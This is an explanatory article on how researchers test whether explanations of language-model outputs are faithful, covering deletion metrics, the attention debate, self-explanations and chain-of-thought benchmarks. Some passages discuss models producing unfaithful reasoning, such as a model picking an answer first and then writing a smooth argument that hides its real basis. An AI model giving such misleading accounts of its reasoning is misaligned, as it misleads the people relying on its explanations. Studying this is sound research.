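# Evaluating the faithfulness of explanations across tasks and inputs, and why its definitions conflict

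## What a faithful explanation is and how it is tested

In research on explaining AI systems, faithfulness means how accurately an explanation of a model's output represents the way the model reached that output. The neural networks behind modern language software turn a text into an answer through a very long series of arithmetic steps, and nobody can find the reason for an answer just by reading those steps. Researchers have built many methods for explaining outputs, and have then had to ask which of the explanations are accurate.

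They do not agree on how to find out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed work on language models and found no consistent formal definition of the property, which some papers called fidelity and others trustworthiness or descriptive accuracy. Six years later Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, could still show that well-known tests sometimes put the same two explanations in opposite orders. (In work on summarisation the word names a different matter, a summary's agreement with its source text, which is the sense in Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, and in Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), *Averaging Bias*.)

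### One review and its explanations

In a made-up example, a classifier sorts short film reviews into positive and negative. Given "A thin plot, but superb acting and a moving finale", it predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.90. All the numbers in this example are also made up.

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance. For this review, it might give 0.40 to "superb", 0.35 to "moving", 0.05 to "acting", −0.25 to "thin" and roughly zero to the rest. A positive number means that the word pushed the classifier towards "positive". A rationale picks out a subset of the input as the basis of the output, without numbers. Here, it would be "superb" and "moving". Researchers often derive a rationale from an attribution by keeping the k words with the highest scores, so they have to choose k. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) used seven datasets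 in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They set k for each dataset to the average length of the human markings.

If the classifier is a language model, it can also explain its own answer in words. Such a self-explanation might read, "The review is positive because the praise for the acting and the ending outweighs the complaint about the plot." Many people also read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, as an explanation.

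In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 short film reviews and score every word of each review between −1 and 1. ChatGPT also gave explanations unprompted. When a user asked only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive, it said yes and pointed to phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate". ChatGPT classified 92% of the 100 reviews correctly when it only had to classify them, 88% when it had to score the words afterwards and 85% when it had to score them first. These gaps amount to at most seven reviews, but they suggest that asking a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour.

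### Convincing people is a separate matter

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. The rationale "superb, moving" is very plausible because most readers would choose those words, but its faithfulness depends on the classifier. A second classifier could also predict "positive" at 0.90 but rely on the word "finale" instead, because the reviews in its training data used that word mostly when the reviewer had enjoyed the film. For this classifier, "superb, moving" would be just as convincing but unfaithful. The faithful rationale would be "finale", which most people would reject.

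Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of how this confusion can do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will offend again, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness, because the legal decision rests on grounds the model never used. Such explanations are easy to produce. One method they describe trains a separate text generator on explanations written by people. The generator learns what human explanations look like, but there is no guarantee that its explanations reflect how the model reasoned.

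The judge is a thought experiment. The nearest recent evidence comes from *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), which tested a model built to predict that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. The 83 participants, recruited online, were split into three groups. The first saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about the model's origin. The second also saw the model's accuracy, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's marks and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it related to how the model decided. The third group agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, against 69.5% for the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. No participant fully worked out what the model was using.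 The study shows that an explanation can raise trust without containing any false statements, though the size of the effect may not carry over to a courtroom, because the participants were lay people and the model was deliberately crude.

Their second case is a fictional interface that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. On the film review, it might highlight "plot" and "acting" for a correct "positive" and the comma for a wrong "negative". Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so they do better at their task. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' better performance shows that plausibility correlates with correctness, but it does not measure faithfulness.

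Something close to this happened in an experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to hard entrance-exam problems were correct; half of the answers were. In one condition, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument for each answer after the fact. People accepted 75.0% of the correct answers when they saw these arguments, against 60.9% when they saw the answer alone, and their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. The paper concludes that such explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but its evidence is weaker for wrong answers. The figures imply that acceptance of those rose from about 53% to about 58%, with only around a hundred judgments behind each percentage. Even so, people's decisions changed, and became slightly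 more accurate, when they saw explanations from a model that had taken no part in producing the answers.

### Why there is no answer key

Faithfulness cannot be tested the way most things in machine learning are, by comparing a model's output with a correct answer that a person has supplied. Someone who reads the film review can say whether it is positive and which words make it so, but would mark "superb" and "moving" for both of the imaginary classifiers, because the review and the output are the same. The marks record how a person would reason about the review. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. For the same reason, nobody can write out correct explanations for a method to learn from.

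Access to a network's internal numbers would not by itself reveal the true explanation, because it is unknown which of the model's decisions correspond to concepts a person could understand. Researchers often lack that access anyway. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out that many large models can only be queried from outside, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that their size makes several older techniques nearly infeasible. Some researchers construct a substitute for the true explanation. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used the output of an attribution method, so its substitute can be no more faithful than that method.

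### Changing the input and watching the model

Researchers can test an explanation with a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input such as deleting or masking some words, and see how the output changes. If a faithful explanation identifies certain words as the basis of the answer, removing them should affect the answer. A metric turns these observations into a faithfulness score. DeYoung and colleagues defined two metrics in *ERASER* that are still in use.

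Here x is the input, R is the rationale, and s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. That class stays fixed, so if the model first predicts "positive" and then predicts another class after some words are removed, s is still the probability of "positive".

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the rationale is removed, and a higher value counts as more faithful. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only the rationale is kept, and a lower value counts as more faithful. The name "sufficiency" can be confusing at first because a fully sufficient rationale scores zero. Both measures can be negative, and a negative comprehensiveness means the model's confidence rises when the rationale is removed.

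Removing the rationale "superb, moving" from the first classifier's input leaves "A thin plot, but acting and a finale". Suppose the probability of "positive" then drops to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Suppose also that the two words alone score 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both results favour the rationale. The table adds three more cases, also with invented numbers.

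| Classifier | Rationale R | s(x) | s(x without R) | s(R alone) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | superb, moving | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| First | superb | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Second | superb, moving | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Second | finale | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The two classifiers gave the same answer with the same confidence, but the perturbations distinguish them. The explanation "superb, moving" scores well on the first classifier and badly on the second, where "finale" scores well despite being implausible. The calculation uses no human opinion about the review.

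The second row shows why DeYoung and colleagues wanted two scores. "Superb" alone is nearly enough for the first classifier to answer "positive", so its sufficiency is good. Deleting it changes little because "moving" still supports that answer, so its comprehensiveness is poor. Tests of this kind work best when each word contributes independently, which is not the case here. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this independence as one of three assumptions underlying the field's practice.

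Plausibility and measured faithfulness can diverge in real data as well as in thought experiments. DeYoung and colleagues compared several attributions of one classifier on film reviews averaging just under 800 words and punctuation marks. To measure comprehensiveness, they deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each review in order of importance and averaged the falls in the score. One attribution used the network's attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to the network's representation of the text. Another came from LIME, which deletes random subsets of words, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. Attention matched the human markings better, scoring 0.417 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while LIME scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for a random ordering of the words. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187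 against 0.129 for attention.

The random ordering scored 0.058 on comprehensiveness, because deleting up to half of a review does some damage whichever words are removed. A score therefore means little without such a baseline for comparison. LIME may also have had an advantage, because it builds its explanations by deleting words and the test scores them the same way. Huang and colleagues noticed a clear case of this with occlusion, a method that deletes one word at a time and takes the change in the prediction as that word's importance. Occlusion did best on a metric that checks whether deleting the top word flips the answer, a result that its definition almost guarantees.

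Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so for the score s they used the confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote beside its answer. When ChatGPT answered first and explained afterwards, its own word scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.27 and a sufficiency of 0.22, compared with 0.27 and 0.20 for LIME and 0.20 and 0.23 for occlusion. Yet the three methods disagreed widely about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that either the metrics could not tell good explanations from bad ones or all three explanations were mediocre.

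More recent work keeps the two names but sometimes changes how the scores are calculated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) checks only whether the predicted label changes, not the size of the fall. Comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the top k parts of the input changes the label and 0 if it does not. Sufficiency is 1 if those parts alone preserve the label, so higher is now better. With the boundary between the labels at 0.5, all four rows of the table would pass this version of sufficiency, including the third, where the rationale is wrong and the classifier is close to guessing at 0.52.

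Low comprehensiveness is also ambiguous. It may mean that the explanation named the wrong words, as in the third row, or that the remaining words could support the same prediction, as in the second. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest that a large language model may also keep predicting a sentiment from what it learned in training, even after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted. They accept that this can count against an explanation that named those words, but they still regard deletion tests as unreliable for such models.

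Shanklin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the rationale being only a list of words. The list can mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to support it. For the first classifier, "superb" is a poor rationale in the first sense and a good one in the second, and listing the word doesn't show which sense was meant.

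## Jacovi and Goldberg's account of the problem

Researchers had no agreed definition of faithfulness, so they tested for some property that they believed a good explanation should have, and the test then served as the definition. Jacovi and Goldberg worked out what would have to be true of models for these tests to work. They found three assumptions, one of which is that words are independent of each other.

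Jacovi and Goldberg presented the three assumptions as a description of existing practice and left it to later work to determine whether they hold. They said they did not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions.

### The model assumption

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg draw two corollaries from it. The first is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The second is that a single explanation is unfaithful if it leads to decisions that differ from the model's.

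Researchers apply the corollary about two models by training a second model to copy the first one's outputs and comparing the two models' explanations. The corollary about a single explanation underlies a measure called fidelity. Some explanations are small models, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Researchers run the tree and the original model on the same inputs and count how often they agree. If an explanation can't be run, researchers show people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's answer. This measures simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs.

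Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reject the assumption with the example of sorting. Insertion sort places each item in turn among those already in order, while merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same result for every list of numbers, but an accurate explanation of one would be false of the other. A method that explained them differently would therefore be correct, yet it would count as unfaithful under the corollary about two models.

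The example refutes only the claim that models with the same predictions must reason the same way. It is still safe to say that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions. A low fidelity score is therefore enough to reject an explanation, because a decision tree that answers differently from the model cannot be reasoning as the model does. A high score is less informative, since the tree may reach the same answers through different reasoning. Simulatability has a further weakness, which Lyu and colleagues call label leakage. An explanation that says only "positive" would let an observer predict the answer perfectly without showing how the model reached it.

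Jacovi and Goldberg also raise the question of what "the same reasoning process" means, without answering it, and recent work suggests that it is hard to answer even with full access to a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers took two different algorithms for this task and looked for places in the network where changing an internal value had the same effect as changing the matching value in the algorithm. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in several places. Under the criteria in use, the network therefore had no unique reasoning process for an explanation to match. These are toy networks, however, and a stricter criterion might single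 out one algorithm.

### The prediction assumption

The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Researchers rely on this assumption in robustness tests, where they change an input slightly, confirm that the output has barely changed, and check whether the explanation has also barely changed.

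Jacovi and Goldberg note that such a test is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it. One counterexample is enough to reject a method, while a proof might require checking the entire input space. They add that the test suits images better than text, because images can be changed by amounts too small to see, while text can only be changed by whole words or characters.

Similar inputs and outputs do not guarantee similar reasoning. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model could label both "cat" with the same confidence and still rely on the body shape in one and the ears in the other.

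Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that this happens in practice. They built a two-stage classifier for sentences from film reviews, so that they could tell which words it relied on without using an attribution, whose reliability was in question. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second chooses the label from those words alone. They then replaced 10% of the words in each sentence with synonyms, searching for the version that most changed the selection without changing the label. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the classifier used none of the words it had originally selected or their synonyms. The figure rose to 50.5% when they replaced 20% of the words.

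Because the researchers searched for the worst case, these figures do not show how often ordinary rewording has the same effect. They also required only that the label stay the same, which is a weak constraint with two labels, since random reasoning would preserve the label half the time. Requiring the model's confidence to stay the same as well might exclude some of the cases. But one such case is enough to show that an unstable explanation is not necessarily unfaithful, because the explanation may have changed with the model's reasoning. Lyu and colleagues advise against using robustness as a test of faithfulness for this reason, though they think stable explanations are easier for people to follow. However, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still lists consistency across similar inputs, and across different configurations of a model,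 as tests of faithfulness.

### The linearity assumption

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the parts contribute independently. Its corollary is that a heat map (an attribution displayed as shading over the text) can be faithful under certain circumstances. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on this assumption, as does any other test in which deleting the highest-scoring words should change the answer.

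Words often interact. Ju and colleagues reproduce a phrase from a customer review, "used to be my favorite", in which the first three words reverse the effect of "favorite". No single number can describe the effect of "favorite" both with and without "used to be".

A deletion test can fail badly when inputs interact, as the "exclusive or" task shows. Suppose a model performs the task with complete confidence, and that deleting an input means setting it to 0. Given 1 and 1, the model outputs 0. Deleting either input alone changes the output to 1, so a rationale that names just one input gets a comprehensiveness of 1, the highest possible. Deleting both gives the model 0 and 0, and it outputs 0 again, so a rationale that names both inputs gets a comprehensiveness of 0, although the answer depends on both.

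Some models satisfy the assumption. A classifier that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores has no interactions between words, so a heat map of those scores describes it exactly. Researchers can't tell from the deletion score alone how far a large network departs from the assumption on a given input.

### Two verdicts on attention

A 2019 dispute over attention weights shows how the choice of assumption can decide the result. Many researchers had taken these weights to show which words were responsible for an output. The networks involved turn each word into an internal representation that also reflects the surrounding words, then use the weights to average these representations.

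In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced the attention weights in trained networks and held everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the network's output was 0.01 with either set, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the output. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

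Across their datasets, they could often find attention weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. The original weights also agreed only modestly with gradient-based scores, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in each input. On a large set of film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Attention did better in a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words may indicate the diagnosis. Moving attention away from those words did change the output for patients who had the disease.

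In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that a network cannot use arbitrary attention weights, because a trained component computes them. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second networks to copy the original's predictions across a whole dataset while keeping their attention as different from the original's as possible.

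They partly succeeded. One such network classified the film reviews as well as the original, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Overall, the attention was harder to shift than the text-by-text search had suggested.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also passed the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. On the film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a second network trained to produce very different ones. They concluded that the original weights carry information about which words matter. On hospital notes about anaemia, however, the original weights and the second network's weights did equally well.

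Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace rely on the prediction assumption, so they treat two different heat maps for one decision as a sufficient counterexample. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption, so they require a counterexample to be a complete second model, not just altered weights that belong to no model.

Neither assumption holds in general, so neither set of counterexamples settles whether attention is faithful. A second network with the same predictions may use a different reasoning process, and its different attention weights could accurately reflect that process. The simpler model's poor results with the divergent weights are consistent with this possibility but do not confirm it.

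The two papers disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as one explanation among several, and say their results should give pause to anyone hoping it will provide the one true account of a model's reasoning. Jain and Wallace accept that several plausible explanations may exist, but think a model should then highlight all of them.

Researchers responded partly by altering the attention mechanism to make its weights more informative, as *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts, and partly by asking why anyone needed attention when other importance scores existed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a later review arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word their instructions forbid. The share of attention on the forbidden word was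 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The paper still treats attention cautiously, as a sign of where information is routed and not as direct evidence that the model uses it.

### Whether strict faithfulness is impossible

Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers in disputes like this one treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, built a counterexample to some method and declared the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because they expected every method to have counterexamples.

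Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), the explanation and the reasoning will diverge on some inputs. No one can dismiss these errors as harmless without correct answers to check them against.

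This argument is invalid. If there are fewer possible explanations than reasoning processes, then by the pigeonhole principle some processes must share an explanation, but that explanation could still be true of all of them. For example, if a classifier reads only the first 500 words of a document, the statement "nothing after the 500th word affects the output" is true on every input, even though it leaves out almost everything the classifier does. Lyu and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, a copy of all the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but which no audience would find convincing.

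The argument also needs the premise that a faithful explanation must capture the whole process in a much simpler form. That is a fair demand on some explanations. Someone who offers a small decision tree as a stand-in for a large network is making a claim about every input, and the tree will very likely be wrong on some of them. But this is an expectation about complicated networks and simple stand-ins, and Jacovi and Goldberg present their own conclusion as an estimate that methods will not meet the standard soon, if at all.

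The record of failed methods supports this estimate less than it might seem to. Many of the counterexamples depend on the model assumption or the prediction assumption, so some may show that an assumption is false rather than that an explanation is bad. The case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree still holds, because a partial claim can be strictly true but cover too little of the model's reasoning to be useful, and coverage comes in degrees.

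### Guidelines for evaluation

Jacovi and Goldberg also set out five rules for anyone who tests faithfulness, each with a reason.

- Say whether the test measures faithfulness or plausibility. The two need different methods, and confusing them misleads people who rely on the result.
- Do not ask people to judge the quality of an explanation. They do not know how the model reasoned, so their judgements measure plausibility.
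- Do not use gold labels, the correct answers that people supply for a dataset. A method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and gold labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do.
- Do not exempt models that their designers call "inherently interpretable". The description is a claim that needs checking, and researchers had said the same of attention before the 2019 papers cast doubt on it.
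- Do not infer faithfulness from how well users perform with an explanation, since the random highlights in the fictional interface helped users too.

Ju and colleagues trained a model on reading-comprehension exams with four possible answers per question, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. Almost anyone marking the evidence for an answer would include the question, so comparing explanations with human markings could penalise one that correctly left it out.

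The rule against human judgement still allows some tests that involve people, such as simulatability tests, in which people predict the model's answer rather than rate the explanation. But Lyu and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction may mean either that the explanation was unfaithful or that the person did not understand it. They endorse the first three rules as the most important and the most ignored, and add that researchers should define faithfulness before testing, state where their test's assumptions fail, and distinguish the model's weaknesses from the explanation's.

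### Two routes to a graded measure

Jacovi and Goldberg call for a definition of faithfulness that would let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. They outline two ways to develop one.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose two ways to measure degrees of faithfulness. The first is to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks. A method might be unfaithful for some question-answering task but faithful for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and they suggest that the grammar or meaning of the texts might account for the difference. The second is to measure faithfulness within a defined region of the input space, such as a neighbourhood of similar inputs or even one input. If researchers could say with some confidence that the explanation of a specific decision was faithful, people could use it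 for that decision even if the method failed elsewhere.

The paper contains no formula for the degree of faithfulness, no threshold for "sufficiently" and no experiment on either route. Jacovi and Goldberg say they have begun work in the area, and they set the formal definitions and the tests as a challenge for the research community. They returned to the definition in a 2021 paper, and other researchers have since developed both routes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) found that some tests of language models' explanations still gave a yes-or-no verdict, while others gave a continuous score.

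The proposal doesn't specify what a degree of faithfulness would measure. Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure both the extent to which an explanation is faithful and the likelihood that it is, and these can differ. One method might always get four-fifths of the reasoning right, while another gets all of it right four times in five and all of it wrong otherwise. A judge deciding a single case would want to know which kind of method produced the explanation.

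Grading faithfulness on a scale does not remove the assumptions either. In the film-review example, the comprehensiveness score of 0.55 for "superb, moving" is already graded, but it is hard to interpret if the words do not contribute independently.

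## The view that faithfulness should be graded by task and model

The best argument for grading faithfulness by model and task, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed, is that people need explanation methods for particular models and tasks. A hospital that uses a classifier to flag signs of diabetes in patients' notes, for example, needs a method that works for that classifier on those notes. Jain and Wallace's counterexamples from film reviews have little relevance to its choice, since attention did better on diabetes notes in their experiments. A general verdict on attention could lead the hospital to reject a method that works on its notes or adopt one that doesn't.

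There is also reason to expect tasks to differ, because the effects of separate words may roughly add up in a film review, while the answer to a reading-comprehension question depends on how the question relates to the passage.

Their proposal can be written as an average score compared with a threshold, where E is the explanation method, M is the model, D is a set of inputs typical of the task, m is a metric that scores one explanation, and t is the threshold.

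F(E, M, D) = the average of m(E, M, x) over every input x in D

E is sufficiently faithful for M on D if F(E, M, D) ≥ t

This version is only an illustration, but it shows that, besides the method and the model, the hospital would have to supply a metric it trusts, a set of notes that resembles the ones it will see in future, and a value for t.

### Self-explanations on four tasks

Madsen and colleagues found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depends on both the task and the model. They asked for explanations that a second query could check. In one example, Llama 2 answered that a candidate with a biology degree was not a good fit for a senior software job. Asked to edit the CV in five words or fewer so that it would answer yes, it changed the degree to computer science. This kind of edit is called a counterfactual explanation. The researchers then gave Llama 2 the edited CV in a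 new session, where the earlier conversation could not influence it, and it answered yes, so the explanation passed.

They also asked models to list the words they could not answer without, or to mask those words in the text. Either explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the masked text.

On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B, and self-masked texts for Falcon 40B. Faithfulness also varied by task. For the largest Llama 2, counterfactuals were faithful only on film reviews, while word lists were faithful only on bAbI, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories, and on RTE, where the model judges whether one passage follows from another.

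The comparison between models is imperfect because the researchers scored each model only on inputs it had classified correctly. This filter is useful because a model that mistakes a positive review for a negative one could otherwise pass by returning it unchanged when asked for a negative version. But the filter relies on gold labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg's rules exclude, and it gives each model a different set of inputs, so a weak model's average may cover mainly easy ones.

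These models date from 2023. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) revisits counterfactual explanations and cites a 2025 paper whose title describes them as unreliable.

### Chains of thought on four tasks

*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks using chains of thought from the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 100 questions each on logic (LogiQA), algebra (AQuA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), plus 78 biomedical questions from a very hard exam (HLE-Bio). The final set had 1,183 chains, each labelled faithful or unfaithful.

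| Answer | Faithful chains | Unfaithful chains | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 23.4% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 51.9% |
| All | 794 | 389 | 32.9% |

A correct answer is therefore no guarantee of a faithful chain, though chains behind wrong answers were more than twice as likely to be labelled unfaithful. (Shen and colleagues put the three smaller groups at nearly 40% of all chains, but their counts give 49%.)

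They conclude that the type of task strongly influences faithfulness. They cite 73 wrong answers with faithful chains in logic and 11 in algebra, and 79 wrong answers with unfaithful chains on misconceptions and 44 in biomedicine. The contrast is weaker when unfaithful chains are counted as a share of wrong answers. The share was 49% (81 of 165) for logic and algebra together and 54% (123 of 228) for the other two tasks. Much of the overall difference between tasks may arise because models get more questions wrong on some of them.

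The results by difficulty have the same problem. On logic, 18.18% of the chains for easy questions were unfaithful, against 38.25% for hard ones, but hard questions also produce more wrong answers. The differences between models can also be small. On algebra, Qwen2.5 was more accurate than Llama 3.1 (88.6% against 75.3%) and had more unfaithful chains (26.0% against 22.0%). With at most 100 chains per model, the gap in faithfulness is about four chains.

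Two experts in language-model reasoning read each question, chain and answer, and independently labeled the chain as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for eight warning signs, such as skipped steps, conclusions reversed without explanation, and too much attention to the chosen answer and too little to the alternatives. They then discussed their disagreements and discarded any case they could not settle. Their final agreement ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement.

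This conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement. The annotators could not see how the model reached its answer, so they could judge only whether the text looked like honest reasoning. If a model jumped from the question to the answer, a chain with a missing step would record that accurately. A model could also choose an answer first and then write a smooth argument for it that shows none of the eight signs.

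One published example, which asked what the word "coma" originally stood for, shows the difficulty. The reasoning chain traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it never stood for a phrase such as "cessation of motor activity". The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows from the etymology, and the text doesn't show how the model chose its answer.

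Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so they use the warning signs as a practical substitute and leave comparing them with the model's internal workings to later research. The signs are some evidence of unfaithfulness, since a chain that argues for one option and then picks another is unlikely to be the whole basis of the answer. But the benchmark supports the claim that the apparent quality of reasoning varies by task better than it supports the claim that faithfulness does.

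### When the inputs change

A faithfulness score from one dataset helps the hospital only if it still holds for next year's notes. Two studies from 2022 tested whether such scores hold on new data, using classifiers much smaller than current language models.

In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and a second network to pick out rationales for its judgments. They then ran both on other texts without further training. The table compares these rationales with random ones, for which they trained a separate classifier. Rationales count as more faithful when their comprehensiveness is higher and their sufficiency is lower.

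| Texts | Comprehensiveness, learned rationales | Comprehensiveness, random rationales | Sufficiency, learned rationales | Sufficiency, random rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (used in training) | 0.319 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.327 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.265 | 0.127 | 0.097 | 0.305 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.232 | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.286 |
| Hate speech | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.297 |
| Offensive language | 0.140 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.249 |
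| Irony | 0.149 | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.258 |

Chan and colleagues describe the scores on the three unseen tasks as similar to those on sentiment, and conclude that faithfulness can carry over to new tasks. That is fair for sufficiency, which improved, but comprehensiveness fell by about half. Its lead over random rationales shrank from 0.148 on film reviews to between 0.017 and 0.039 on the unseen tasks. If the hospital required a comprehensiveness of at least 0.2, the method would pass on all three kinds of review and fail on all three unseen tasks, whereas it would pass on all of them if the requirement were a sufficiency of at most 0.2.

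These also probably weren't new tasks for the classifier. Nobody had trained it to detect hate speech or irony, and it was very bad at both. It was presumably still sorting texts by sentiment. If so, the experiment tested explanations of the same behaviour on unfamiliar texts.

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that the faithfulness scores of attributions often rose when a classifier moved to texts from a different source, though they had expected the scores to fall. They used rescaled versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, where higher scores are better on both. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, they tested DeepLift, a method that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input. Its comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp reviews and 0.23 on long film reviews.

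The random baseline explains the rise, since it went from 0.12 to 0.19 over the same change of texts and DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. Sufficiency could be even more misleading. When the same classifier moved from Yelp to short film reviews, the best attribution method's score rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but the score for random orderings rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the lead fell by more than half. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments was applied to grocery reviews, random orderings matched or beat three of the five attribution methods on comprehensiveness.

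Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading, and recommend using a method on new texts only if it beats a random ordering there.

In the closest recent result, Shen and colleagues found that 20.22% of chains were unfaithful on the biomedical questions they class as familiar, and 73.91% on those they class as out of distribution. That is a large drop in faithfulness if the labels are right, but 73.91% is 17 chains out of 23, or a multiple of that, so the second group may be very small.

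### Comparing scores from two models

Grading by model invites people to compare models, and the usual scores do not support that comparison. Many studies use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the fall in the model's score as words disappear one at a time. If an input x has N parts and f(x) is the model's output, then

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i from 1 to N, of [f(x) − f(x without the first i parts)]

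Removing the parts from most to least important gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing them in the opposite order gives a version of sufficiency. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed in *Normalized AOPC* that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model.

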